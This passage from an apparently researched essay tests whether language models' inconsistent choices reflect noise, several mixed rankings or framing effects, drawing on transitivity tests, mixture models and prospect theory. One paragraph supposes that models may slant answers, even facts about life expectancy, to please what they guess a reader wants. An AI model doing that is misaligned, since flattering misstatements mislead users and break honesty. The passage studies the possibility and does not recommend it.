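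A chooser can also stay within the limit while being inconsistent every time. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, imagines someone who answers all three questions in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 every preference is reversed. Every round contains a cycle, but the left side of the limit is 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98. Birnbaum recommends looking at the whole pattern of answers in each round, and asking each question twice per round to estimate how often the person makes mistakes.

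This suggests a test for language models. Suppose one self always picks A over B and C over D, the other always picks the opposite, and each is in charge half the time. Each choice, taken alone, will split 50/50. But if one self stays in charge for a whole conversation, the model will always pick either A and C or B and D. Independent noise would produce all four combinations equally often.

A model might also make its second answer consistent with its first simply because the first is already in the conversation. To rule this out, researchers could have the model write an opening paragraph, make two copies of the conversation, and ask a different question in each. If the paragraph has settled which self is answering, the two answers should still be correlated, even though neither copy contains the other's answer.

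### The same few rankings in every context

The most useful version of the theory gives every context the same few selves and lets only their weights change. Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama (2014), in *A Topic Modeling Approach to Ranking*, built a model like this for people who compare products or films. Everyone shares a few rankings, perhaps one that reflects price and another that reflects brand, but each person mixes them in different proportions. For a language model, contexts take the place of people:

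P(A over B in context *c*) = *w*(*c*) × P₁(A over B) + (1 − *w*(*c*)) × P₂(A over B)

Here P₁ and P₂ are how often the first and second selves prefer A, and *w*(*c*) is how often the first self makes the choice in context *c*. Ding and colleagues assume that each ranking is strict, so P₁ and P₂ are 0 or 1. *Learning Mixed Membership Mallows Models from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) extends the idea to noisy rankings.

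A model with two selves has far fewer parameters than one with a separate utility function for each of five contexts. A utility function over 50 options has 49 free parameters, because only the differences between scores matter. Two selves need 98 of these, plus one weight for each context, which makes 103. Five separate functions need 5 × 49 = 245. The advantage shrinks quickly as selves are added. Three selves need 157 parameters, four need 211, and five need 265, which is more than the separate functions need.

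Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, which covers 50 outcomes in five contexts, suits this test. A fair comparison would test each description on choices the researchers left out when fitting it, since a description with more parameters will nearly always fit the original data better. The test may need a lot of data because the overall rankings were very similar across contexts, so any two selves would have to agree about most outcomes or have similar weights in every context.

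Researchers also need to be able to work out the selves' rankings, and one context is often not enough. If a model chooses each of three options over each other option half the time, it could be using an equal mix of the ranking ABC and its reverse, or of all six possible rankings. Ding and colleagues show that their method can recover the rankings from many people's choices if each ranking orders at least one pair differently from all the others. The adviser's rankings meet this condition. Only the Monday ranking puts A over C, so the share of times she picks A over C equals that ranking's weight. For two noisy rankings of four or more options, *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) proves that there is almost always only one solution, apart from the order in which the two rankings are listed. But Ding and colleagues' guarantee requires many people, and five contexts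 is very few.

### Predictions for new contexts and new tasks

Shared rankings predict precisely how far choices move. Suppose one self is in charge 20% of the time in news articles, 40% in vlogs and 60% in Reddit posts. The table shows how often the model would then pick the first option in two unrelated pairs.

| Pair | First self alone | Second self alone | News | Vlog | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
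| Kayak or concert | 90% | 20% | 34% | 48% | 62% |
| Dog or cat | 30% | 70% | 62% | 54% | 46% |

Going from news to vlog moves the first pair by 14 points and the second by −8. Going from news to Reddit moves them twice as much, by 28 and −16. If there are two selves, the Reddit shift has to be twice the vlog shift for all 1,225 pairs of 50 options, because only the weight on each self has changed.

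Each new context then adds only one unknown number, which is how often the first self is in charge. If the model picks the kayak 55% of the time in a school essay, the first self must be in charge half the time, so the model should pick the dog 50% of the time. The rate at which the model picks each option must also fall between the rates at which each self would pick it alone. If the model picked the dog 85% of the time, no mix of the existing selves could explain it, and the theory would need another self. If every new context needs another self, the theory has failed.

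New tasks are a harder test, because a self is supposed to keep its preferences across tasks. Weights estimated from choices between outcomes should also predict how the same contexts change the model's choices between countries. And if a self strongly prefers one charity, that preference should appear in the advice it gives and the prices it sets as well as in its forced choices, as long as the new task doesn't change which self responds.

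The hardest alternative to distinguish from turn-taking selves is a single chooser that weighs two considerations differently in each context. Both explanations need about the same number of parameters, so parameter counts can't distinguish them. But the single chooser combines the considerations before choosing, so it averages utilities instead of probabilities. Suppose one consideration alone would lead it to pick A 99% of the time and the other alone would lead it to pick A 20% of the time. With equal weights, two selves taking turns would pick A about 60% of the time (the average of 99% and 20%). The single chooser averages the log-odds, 4.60 and −1.39, and picks A 83% of the time. The two predictions are almost the same when preferences are mild, so a test would need pairs where at least one self has a strong preference.

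The table sets out what each explanation predicts in its simplest form.

| Explanation | Choices within one context | Change between contexts | Two answers after the same opening text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise around one ranking | No cycles, apart from sampling error | The favourite in each pair stays the same | Independent |
| Single chooser with changing weights | No cycles, apart from sampling error | Log-odds shift in the same ratio for every pair | Independent, unless the text changes the weights |
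| No settled preference | Cycles of any strength are possible | No common pattern | No firm prediction |
| Two selves taking turns | Within the limit on mixtures | Probabilities shift in the same ratio for every pair | Related, if the text settles which self is in charge |

Two turn-taking selves with strict rankings can't produce a cycle, in which the model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each more than half the time. If one self has more than half the weight, the majority choice in every pair follows its ranking, and a strict ranking contains no cycle. If the weights are equal, an option wins more than half the time only when both selves prefer it, so a cycle would have to appear in both rankings. A reliable cycle within one context would therefore rule out two such selves, and the theory would need at least three.

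The explanation that a model has no settled preference is harder to refute than the others, because it allows almost any pattern of choices. It would be much less appealing if a few shared rankings, fitted to the model's choices in some contexts and tasks, accurately predicted its choices in others.

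## Is there noise around one ranking, or are several rankings mixed together?

A single ranking with equal noise on every option doesn't fit language models' choices, and a mixture of several rankings often predicts them better. But a single ranking can produce much of the same pattern if some options have more noise than others. Several rankings also appear when models answer factual questions, such as which of two cities is larger, so they are poor evidence for several selves.

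### Asking the same question again

How often a model contradicts itself when the prompt stays exactly the same depends heavily on the model and the task.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict the emoji that goes with a tweet. They ran each prompt five times at a temperature of 0.2, a setting that keeps randomness low. For more than half of the tweets, the five answers were not all the same. But both models were highly consistent on mathematics problems.

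A model with a clear favourite answer can easily disagree with itself across five runs. If it gives that answer 85% of the time, it will give it five times in a row only 44% of the time (0.85^5 ≈ 0.44). Zhang, Chen and colleagues also found that the answers varied around a centre, with the models returning to the same emoji, often a wrong one. But the models were guessing which emoji had been recorded as the answer, so the result measures uncertainty more than preference.

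Other models are much steadier. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models answered as individual survey respondents, ten times for each respondent at the same low temperature. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 in both tests, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 in one and 0.77 in the other. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), three repeats of the same question about a story gave a split verdict only 2.5% to 4.0% of the time, depending on how the question was phrased.

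Rewording a question usually affects whether a model answers correctly more than repeating it does. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared the two in twelve combinations of a model and a set of factual questions. In eleven, two answers to different wordings were more likely to differ in correctness than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on one set, the figures were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording.

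### Where the randomness comes from

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that when the answer is a single token, such as "A" or "B", the randomness matches the logistic formula exactly. The model calculates a score for each possible token. The software then does the equivalent of adding random noise to every score and picking the highest, and the temperature sets the size of the noise. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the software picks A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99.3% of the time at 0.2.

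When a model answers without writing out its reasoning first, its scores for the options are the same on every run, and the software picks an answer at random using the odds those scores give. Different answers therefore can't come from one self taking over on the first run and another on the second. If the model writes out its reasoning first, a chance difference in an early word can change the rest of the reasoning and the answer.

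A set of choices with this kind of noise may not follow one consistent ranking. "A or B?" and "B or C?" are separate prompts, and the model may score B differently in each. Researchers therefore have to check whether a single ranking fits the choices taken together.

### Seven models and four kinds of comparison

Chawla and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to distinguish noise around one ranking from a mixture of several. They tested seven models with publicly available weights, from OLMo 3 7B to Qwen 3.6 35B, on four tasks. Two were matters of judgement: which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's answers to them. The other two tasks were factual: which US city has more people, and which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life.

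Each task had 50 options, which make 1,225 pairs. Every model received every pair in four wordings and both orders, several times each. For the jokes, two of the wordings described the model as a professional comedian and the other two gave it no role. The options had random letters as labels instead of always "A" and "B".

### A stricter test for noise

Chawla and colleagues tested the noise explanation using a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A should beat C at least 80% of the time, the larger of the two rates. The gap between A and C is wider than either of the other gaps, so noise should reverse the result less often. The standard models of pairwise choice satisfy this condition (*Models for Paired Comparison Data*, 2012).

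For each set of three options, they measured how far the results fell short. If A beats C only 65% of the time in the example above, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. If A beats C at least 80% of the time, the shortfall is zero.

Some shortfall will appear by chance because the rates come from a limited number of answers. To estimate how much, they calculated each option's average win rate and fitted a curve that turns the gap between two averages into a probability of winning. The curve could take any shape, as long as it never fell and gave 50% when there was no gap. They then simulated 1,000 experiments from this curve and compared the simulated shortfalls with the real one.

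The real shortfall was too large for noise to explain in nearly every combination of model and task. It was still too large when each combination of wording and order was analyzed separately. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. The smallest excess is statistically significant but hardly matters in practice.

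The violations therefore don't depend on mixing different wordings or orders. This gives little support to the multiple-selves explanation, because the violations appear without any change of context.

The letters are a weaker control. Chawla and colleagues describe a procedure in which the program drew two letters for each pair and kept them for every wording, order and repeat. If a model is biased towards one of those letters, the bias favours the same option in every trial with the same order.

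Suppose a model has one ranking and prefers A to B by 0.2 in log-odds, B to C by 0.2, and A to C by 0.4. Suppose also that the letters used to label the answers add a pull of 0.5 towards A in the first pair, B in the second and C in the third. A then beats B 67% of the time, B beats C 67% of the time, and C beats A 52% of the time. A single ranking combined with a bias towards certain letters therefore produces a cycle. Chawla and colleagues mention that the test could be repeated with the letters held constant, but they focused on wording and order.

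### One ranking can fail the test

Unequal noise can break strong transitivity by a wide margin, even with one ranking. In Mazeika and colleagues' formula, suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1.1, 0.1 and 0, and noise scales of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. The model has one ranking, A above B above C, but is very unsure about C. The formula gives:

A over B: Φ(1.0 / √(0.5² + 0.5²)) = Φ(1.41) ≈ 92%

B over C: Φ(0.1 / √(0.5² + 5²)) = Φ(0.02) ≈ 51%

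A over C: Φ(1.1 / √(0.5² + 5²)) = Φ(0.22) ≈ 59%

Strong transitivity requires A to beat C at least 92% of the time. A beats C only 59% of the time, even though there is just one ranking. So Chawla and colleagues claim too much when they write that no single utility function, "however noisy", can explain their results.

Unequal noise seems quite likely for a language model. Its training data probably contains much more about New York than about a mid-sized city, so its estimates of the mid-sized city's population should vary more.

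The term "random utility" has a narrow and a broad meaning. Chawla and colleagues use it for models in which every option gets independent noise of the same kind, and under that definition strong transitivity always holds. Economists often use it more broadly, for any model in which the utilities vary from one choice to the next. Wasson and colleagues use the broad definition, under which a mixture of rankings is a random utility model. So a result that rejects random utility in the narrow sense doesn't reject it in the broad sense.

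### Majority cycles are better evidence

A majority cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than half the time, is harder to explain as noise around one ranking. When the noise follows a bell curve, the option with the higher average utility wins more than half the time, however large the noise is. In the example above, A still beats C 59% of the time. The majority results therefore follow the order of the average utilities, so they can't form a cycle.

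This argument relies on the noise being symmetric. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, give a counterexample with four dice, where each die is an option and its roll is the option's utility on that occasion:

| Die | Sides |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 |

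A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Lopsided noise around a single ranking can therefore produce a majority cycle. But the noise has to be arranged in a rather particular way, so a reliable majority cycle is still much stronger evidence against one noisy ranking than a failure of strong transitivity is.

Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, split a set of pairwise preferences into a part that fits a ranking and a part that goes round in a circle. In their example with three options, strong transitivity fails once the circular part is more than half as large as the ranking part, but a majority cycle appears only when the circular part is more than twice as large.

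Chawla and colleagues give one example of a majority cycle. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But 50 options can form 19,600 sets of three, so one example is weak evidence. Their checks with fixed wording and order measure the size of the shortfalls, not the number of majority cycles.

Such cycles are uncommon in other tests. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios and corrected for position effects. When Claude Haiku 4.5 chose portfolio A over B and B over C, it also chose A over C 85.7% of the time. Every other model did so at least 95.7% of the time. But portfolios with a stated return and risk are easy to compare, so jokes or moral dilemmas may produce more cycles.

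A small experiment can miss a cycle, so failing to find one doesn't prove there is none. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the usual test by assuming there is a cycle until the data rule it out. If the higher-ranked option wins 60% of the time in each of three pairs, the paper's formula requires about 105 comparisons per pair.

### Fitting several rankings

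Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture model with up to five rankings. On each choice, the model first picks one of its rankings, each with a fixed weight. It then either tosses a fair coin or follows the logistic formula for that ranking. They added the coin toss because language models sometimes decline to choose between two people and say that they are picking at random. The probability of choosing A over B is:

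P(A over B) = Σ *w*ₖ × [*c*ₖ/2 + (1 − *c*ₖ) / (1 + e^−(*u*ₖ(A) − *u*ₖ(B)))]

Here *w*ₖ is the weight of ranking *k*, *c*ₖ is how often it leads to a coin toss, and *u*ₖ gives its scores. Suppose the first ranking has a weight of 70% and puts A ahead by 2 points, the second has a weight of 30% and puts B ahead by 2 points, and each leads to a coin toss 10% of the time. The model then picks A 84% of the time under the first ranking and 16% under the second, so it picks A 64% of the time overall.

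To count the rankings, they used an effective number that takes the weights into account:

effective number = e^(−Σ *w*ₖ ln *w*ₖ)

Two rankings with equal weights count as 2, but two weighted 90% and 10% count as 1.38. Five equally weighted rankings give the maximum, 5. The measure ignores how much the rankings disagree, so two nearly identical rankings with equal weights also count as 2.

The table gives the results. A dagger marks a fit that did not settle reliably on one answer.

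| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64† | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49† | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97† |

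The highest figures, 4.89 and 4.86, are almost at the limit of 5. Those models may have more than five rankings, or a mixture of rankings may be the wrong way to describe them, in which case the spare rankings are all used to make up for the poor fit.

Chawla and colleagues checked their method on artificial data with a known number of rankings. It worked well with up to four rankings, but less well with five, or when the rankings were very similar or the choices very noisy. But they generated all the data from the mixture model itself, and didn't check how many rankings the method finds when there is only one and the noise is unequal.

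It would probably find more than one ranking. In the earlier example, C's utility varies so much that it is higher than A's in 41% of draws and usually the lowest in the rest. A mixture could describe this with two rankings that order A and B the same way but put C at the top in one and at the bottom in the other.

The number of rankings also has little to do with the size of the violations that motivated the mixture. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B exceeded the expected shortfall by 3.3 points yet needed only one ranking, while GPT-OSS 20B exceeded it by 2.6 points and needed nearly four. OLMo 3 7B exceeded it by 7.7 points on half-lives and also needed only one. Several rankings don't seem to account for the violations of strong transitivity in these cases.

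### Predicting pairs the model hasn't seen

With 50 options, a mixture of five rankings has 254 free parameters, compared with 50 for one ranking that includes the coin toss, so Chawla and colleagues tested both models on pairs left out of the fitting. They fitted each model to the answers for four fifths of the pairs, predicted the answers for the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every fifth.

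This is a good test because a model can't pass it by memorising results. To predict how Denver will do against Detroit without having seen that pair, it has to use how each city did against the others. A pull toward one letter can't easily explain success either, because the program drew the letters separately for each pair.

The mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking in most combinations of model and task, with the largest gains for moral dilemmas and half-lives. This is evidence that the choices have more structure than one ranking with equal noise allows.

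The gains were small or absent for jokes and cities. The table doesn't support Chawla and colleagues' suggestion that this is because the fits there were close to a single ranking. OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.86 on cities, and five of the seven models needed more than one ranking for jokes. A high effective number apparently doesn't guarantee better predictions.

The comparison also leaves out the most obvious rival, one ranking with a separate noise scale for each option. For 50 options, this needs only 98 parameters. If it predicted the missing pairs as well as the mixture does, there would be little reason to prefer several rankings. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that the noise on related options may rise and fall together. Their method can't distinguish this from several rankings.

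### How pooling can create extra rankings

The mixture fits have another problem, which the tests at a fixed wording and order avoid. Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixtures to answers pooled from all four wordings and both orders. Wasson and colleagues show what pooling can do with an example of two sets of choices:

| Set of choices | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 60% | 90% |
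| Second | 20% | 90% | 0% |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% |

The first set fits the ranking A, B, C and the second fits B, C, A. Neither set contains a cycle, but their average does. Averaging can also hide a failure of the mixture explanation, as it did in Wasson and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

If a model followed one ranking when told to be a comedian and another when given no role, the pooled answers would look like a mixture. Such role-dependent switching would fit the multiple-selves explanation better than random switching within one prompt. But the published mixture models don't show whether it happens, because they don't record which wording produced which answer.

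When Wasson and colleagues tested each set of judgements separately, a single noisy ranking did better than a mixture. The two teams set different standards for a single ranking, which is why their findings look contradictory. Wasson and colleagues required only that the higher-ranked option win at least half the time, which allows unequal noise. Chawla and colleagues required equal noise, which is much easier to reject. The models often had one ranking but seldom followed it firmly. When Wasson and colleagues raised their threshold to 90%, only 8 of the 60 sets passed, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V3.2 followed a ranking in 9 of its 12 sets but never met the 90% standard.

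Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture could match the probabilities. Chawla and colleagues instead tested whether a mixture predicted better than one equally noisy ranking, which a mixture can do even if it is wrong.

Some choices fit neither description. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two, and the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other changed in all twelve models, by very different amounts. Fixed scores with equal noise would not produce this change, and neither would selves that take turns at fixed rates, since none of them should prefer the worst portfolio. The models most sensitive to an option's position in the list tended to shift the most, so the longer list may have caused part of the change.

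### Are the extra rankings selves?

The factual tasks are the best reason to doubt that several rankings mean several sets of preferences. Comparing the populations of two cities doesn't require preferences, yet fitting the models' answers took more than one ranking in over half of the factual tests. In the table, the effective number of rankings averages 2.3 for the two factual tasks and 2.4 for the two judgement tasks.

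Chawla and colleagues trace some of this to inconsistent rankings of particular cities. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers, two rankings with a combined weight of 41% put Denver third among the 50 cities, while the ranking with the most weight put it 41st. (Denver is the 19th-largest US city.) Sets of three cities that included Denver violated strong transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% on average. Qwen 2.5 14B's rankings of Louisville were similarly inconsistent.

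DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it may recall a different figure for Denver on different runs. As with option C, one ranking with an unusually large noise scale for Denver would describe this more simply and plausibly than a separate self that believes the city is huge.

Chawla and colleagues attribute multiple rankings of facts to confusion, but multiple rankings of people or jokes to a plurality of values. They suggest that this "parliament of thoughts" comes from training on text by millions of people who disagree. That is plausible, but the same method produces both results, and the fits alone don't separate a conflict of values from uncertainty about an option, since a model could be unsure how to treat an executive just as it could be unsure of Denver's size.

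The human data from the Moral Machine are a clearer case of several rankings mixed together. One ranking, with a weight of 59%, gives priority to saving children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, gives priority to doctors and executives at their expense, and a third, with 15%, is harder to interpret. The first two reflect recognisable moral outlooks, and the different rankings could come from the many different people who supplied the answers.

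The models' rankings are less clear. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral dilemmas, and it had a correlation of 0.68 with the most common human ranking. Describing the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B took about two rankings, and neither matched either of the main human outlooks. One of them protected pregnant women but sacrificed children and babies in strollers. A self could hold strange values, but you'd also expect a ranking that makes little sense if the mixture were fitting noise.

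Gemma 4 31B also had about three rankings for jokes. If these belonged to three selves, all three would have to agree about whom to sacrifice. That's possible, but Chawla and colleagues fitted each task separately, so their results don't show that a ranking of jokes and a ranking of people belong to the same self.

Qwen 2.5 14B is also hard to describe as literally switching between rankings. It answers without reasoning first, so it has little opportunity to settle into different outlooks on different runs, yet describing its answers about half-lives took the equivalent of 4.48 rankings. In a model like this, the rankings are more likely a convenient summary of the odds it calculates for each pair.

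Chawla and colleagues write that models choose as if they had several rankings, but say explicitly that they are not proposing a mechanism. They note that nobody has confirmed the rankings independently, and suggest looking for them in the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

They could use their existing data to test more directly whether context brings out different selves. If the instruction to be a comedian brings out a different self, one of the rankings that all four wordings share should get more weight under the two comedian prompts.

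## Could a single chooser explain the shifts after all?

A single chooser could produce many of the shifts in language models' choices, though different shifts need different explanations. Describing outcomes as gains or losses can change the reference point against which a chooser judges them. The wording or the task can also give information about what the person asking wants. And if a model has no settled preference between two options, the wording can affect which one it chooses without changing any preference.

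### Measuring outcomes from a reference point

Prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people choose under risk, scores outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Its value function has one formula for a gain of *x* and another for a loss of *x*:

*v*(gain of *x*) = *x*^0.88

*v*(loss of *x*) = −2.25 × *x*^0.88

The numbers 0.88 and 2.25 are typical values for people. Because the exponent is below 1, each additional life saved or lost counts slightly less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than an equal gain. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but the reversal appears without that step.)

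In the disease problem, the word "saved" sets the reference point as all 600 people dying, so survivors count as gains. The word "die" sets it as the present, when everyone is alive, so deaths count as losses.

| Wording | Certain program | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| "Saved" | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 |
| "Die" | −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439 | −2.25 × ⅔ × 600^0.88 ≈ −418 |

The certain program scores higher under the first wording, and the gamble scores higher under the second. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie explain in their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* that, in this theory, the wording influences what the chooser counts as a gain or a loss. The reference point moves but the value function stays the same, so a gain-loss effect alone is not evidence of several selves.

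The factor of 2.25 multiplies both scores in the bottom row, so it can't affect which is higher. Any exponent between 0 and 1 produces the reversal, even in a chooser that weighs losses and gains equally. The low estimates of loss aversion in language models therefore don't count against this explanation.

The function also predicts that, with these numbers, the wording should decide the choice only if the certain program saves between 173 and 221 people. If it saves fewer, the chooser should take the gamble under both wordings, and if it saves more, the chooser should take the certain program. A single exponent determines both switching points, whereas a cautious self and a gambling self could have any two. Researchers could test this on a model by varying how many people the certain program saves.

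This explanation fits the disease problem, in which all six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested gambled more under loss wording when they had no information cards. It also fits the steadier choices of models that calculate average payoffs. Averaging amounts to using an exponent of 1, which gives the two programs equal value.

A single chooser with a reference point explains other results less well. Loss wording made models more cautious in Zhang and colleagues' advice cases. In Payne's mathematical notation, GPT-4o and o3 took the certain option even when a loss was at stake, although an exponent below 1 favours the gamble for losses. It's also hard to see how the reference point would differ between a school essay and a Reddit post.

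### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

Two descriptions can be logically equivalent and still carry different information. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, call frames information-equivalent only if a listener can't infer anything relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice of frame. Speakers rarely pick their words at random. They are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full, and more likely to mention a research team's successes rather than its failures if the team is generally impressive.

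Listeners draw inferences from a speaker's choice of wording. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until each was half full. When the experimenter asked for "a half-empty cup", participants more often offered the one that had started full. Similarly, a patient whose doctor mentions the 20% of people who stay sick, rather than the 80% who recover, may reasonably suspect that other treatments do better. When McKenzie and colleagues gave this case to participants, just over half thought the patient would do well to let the doctor's wording influence them.

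Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, tested whether such inferences can cause a framing effect. One group of students rated a basketball player on a scale from 0 to 10, after reading either that he "made 40% of his shots" or that he "missed 60% of his shots". The ratings averaged 4.93 with the first wording and 3.42 with the second.

A second group read the same descriptions but estimated how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" guessed that a typical player makes 42% of shots, while those who read "missed" guessed 49%. The experimenters then gave each estimate to someone in a third group, along with a description saying that the player made 40% of shots and missed 60%. Although nobody in this group saw a one-sided frame, they rated the player at 5.50 if their estimate came from someone who had read "made" and at 4.46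 if it came from someone who had read "missed".

So the inference alone was enough to produce a framing effect. This effect was about half the size of the ordinary one, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment can't show whether inference accounts for all of the ordinary effect. The story also called the player's performance "quite unusual", which may have pushed the estimates further from 40%. In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball reacted much less to "made" and "missed", presumably because they already knew what was typical, but they reacted as strongly as anyone else to a medical treatment described by its survival or death rate.

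Language models learn from text in which people chose their words for a reason, so they may have learned to infer those reasons from the wording, as people do. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' advice cases, where the wording described only the action under consideration. A user who mentions the chance of failure may well have doubts about the plan, and those doubts would be some reason for a model to advise against it.

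The disease problem is harder to explain this way. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established this explanation for it, because each frame describes both programs in the same terms. Even if "saved" signals optimism, it is unclear why optimism should favour the certain program over the gamble.

Another proposal is that people read the certain option differently depending on its wording. "200 people will be saved" may suggest that at least 200 will be, which makes the program sound better than "400 people will die" does. An experiment that McKenzie and colleagues cite found no framing effect when the certain option mentioned both the 200 people saved and the 400 not saved. But they doubt that this reading explains framing effects in general, because similar effects occur with sums of money, where "at least" is a less natural reading.

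A menu can also give the chooser information, as it may for the diner who switches to steak when frog's legs are available. Kalai and colleagues credit this explanation to the economist Amartya Sen. They also mention people who order the second-cheapest wine, perhaps because they think the cheapest is undrinkable. Similarly, when Buchanan and Foster added a plainly worse portfolio and the models' choices between the other two changed, the extra portfolio may have suggested what returns and risks are normal.

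### Guessing what the user wants

A chooser that tries to please its audience will choose differently for different audiences, even if its aim never changes. Suppose a model wants to pick whichever prize most of its audience would like. If it believes that 70% of vlog viewers but only 40% of newspaper readers would prefer a concert to a kayak, it will pick the concert in the vlog and the kayak in the news article.

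A single chooser that adapts its answers to what it thinks the reader wants could explain some of the shifts that Trhlik and colleagues found between writing tasks. It could also explain why Claude Mythos Preview chose a higher share of welfare interventions when the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, if the model guessed what the team hoped to hear. This explanation is more troubling for Claude Sonnet 4.6's changing answers about life expectancy. A reader's wishes don't affect how long people live, so the model would have had to slant the facts to please the reader.

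Researchers could adapt the basketball design to test whether a model's choices shift because its guess about the reader changes or because its own preference does. In one set of conversations, the model would see the writing task and the two options, and report which option the reader would want. In another set, it would see only the bare question and one of these reports. If its choices shifted as much as they do in the full writing task, the guess about the reader would be enough to explain the shift.

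The reverse test would keep the writing task but state the reader's wishes in the same words each time. If the shift disappeared, it probably came from the model's guesses about those wishes. If it persisted, the task must affect the choice in some other way, possibly by changing what the model prefers.

The prompt could say that a coin toss decided whether to describe the options as gains or losses, which would make the wording uninformative. If the framing effect persisted, it would be harder to interpret, because the model might still draw inferences from the wording. Leong and colleagues suspect that people make such inferences largely without noticing.

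Anthropic's tests showed that Mythos Preview can distinguish what it would choose from what would help most, but they don't show which of the two it gives as its answer when the prompt doesn't specify.

### Agamemnon's choice

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that a rational person can knowingly rank the same act differently under two descriptions. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the king in Greek myth who must sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis before his fleet can sail for Troy. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. But he knows that following Artemis's will means murdering his daughter. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical.

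Lau replies in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle* that these are preferences "all else being equal". Someone who prefers coffee to tea doesn't contradict themselves by choosing tea over an expensive, watery coffee. Likewise, Agamemnon can generally prefer almost anything to murdering his daughter and still decide, all things considered, to do it. His final judgement about the act is then the same under either description.

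This reply would also fit a language model that generally favours human life but ranks something else higher in a particular case. It works less well for the disease problem, because the facts that might override a general preference are the same under both wordings.

*Competing reasons, incomplete preferences, and framing effects* (2022) also rejects the quasi-cyclical description. It offers one alternative for a ranking of which acts are better by the agent's own standards, and another for a ranking that summarises what the agent is disposed to do. A utility function fitted to a language model's choices summarises its dispositions, so it can be accurate even if the model has no view about which option is better.

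Also, giving different answers to two equivalent descriptions looks irrational only if the chooser realises they are equivalent. Fisher argues that many apparent framing effects don't violate description invariance, partly for this reason. A model that answers immediately may not connect 200 survivors with 400 deaths. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when Zhang and colleagues told the models to work out both probabilities in their advice cases, many of the changes remained.

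### When neither option is better

Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, think Bermúdez's conclusion is largely right but is better supported by a simpler idea. Standard theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person prefers the first, prefers the second, or values them exactly equally. Sher and McKenzie see no reason why rationality should require this. Someone might value a mug at somewhere between $5 and $10 but have no exact price at which keeping the mug and taking the money are equally good.

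Having no settled preference between two options is different from valuing them equally. Someone who values two jobs exactly equally will prefer whichever one comes with a small raise, but someone with no settled preference between them may still have none after the raise.

For example, suppose someone scores jobs on how interesting they are and how well they pay. The person thinks one point of interest is worth between two and three points of pay, and can't be more precise. Job A scores 5 for interest and 5 for pay, and Job B scores 4 for interest and 7.5 for pay. Job A+ is the same as Job A but with a pay score of 5.2.

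| Value of one point of interest | Job A | Job A+ | Job B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points of pay | 15 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
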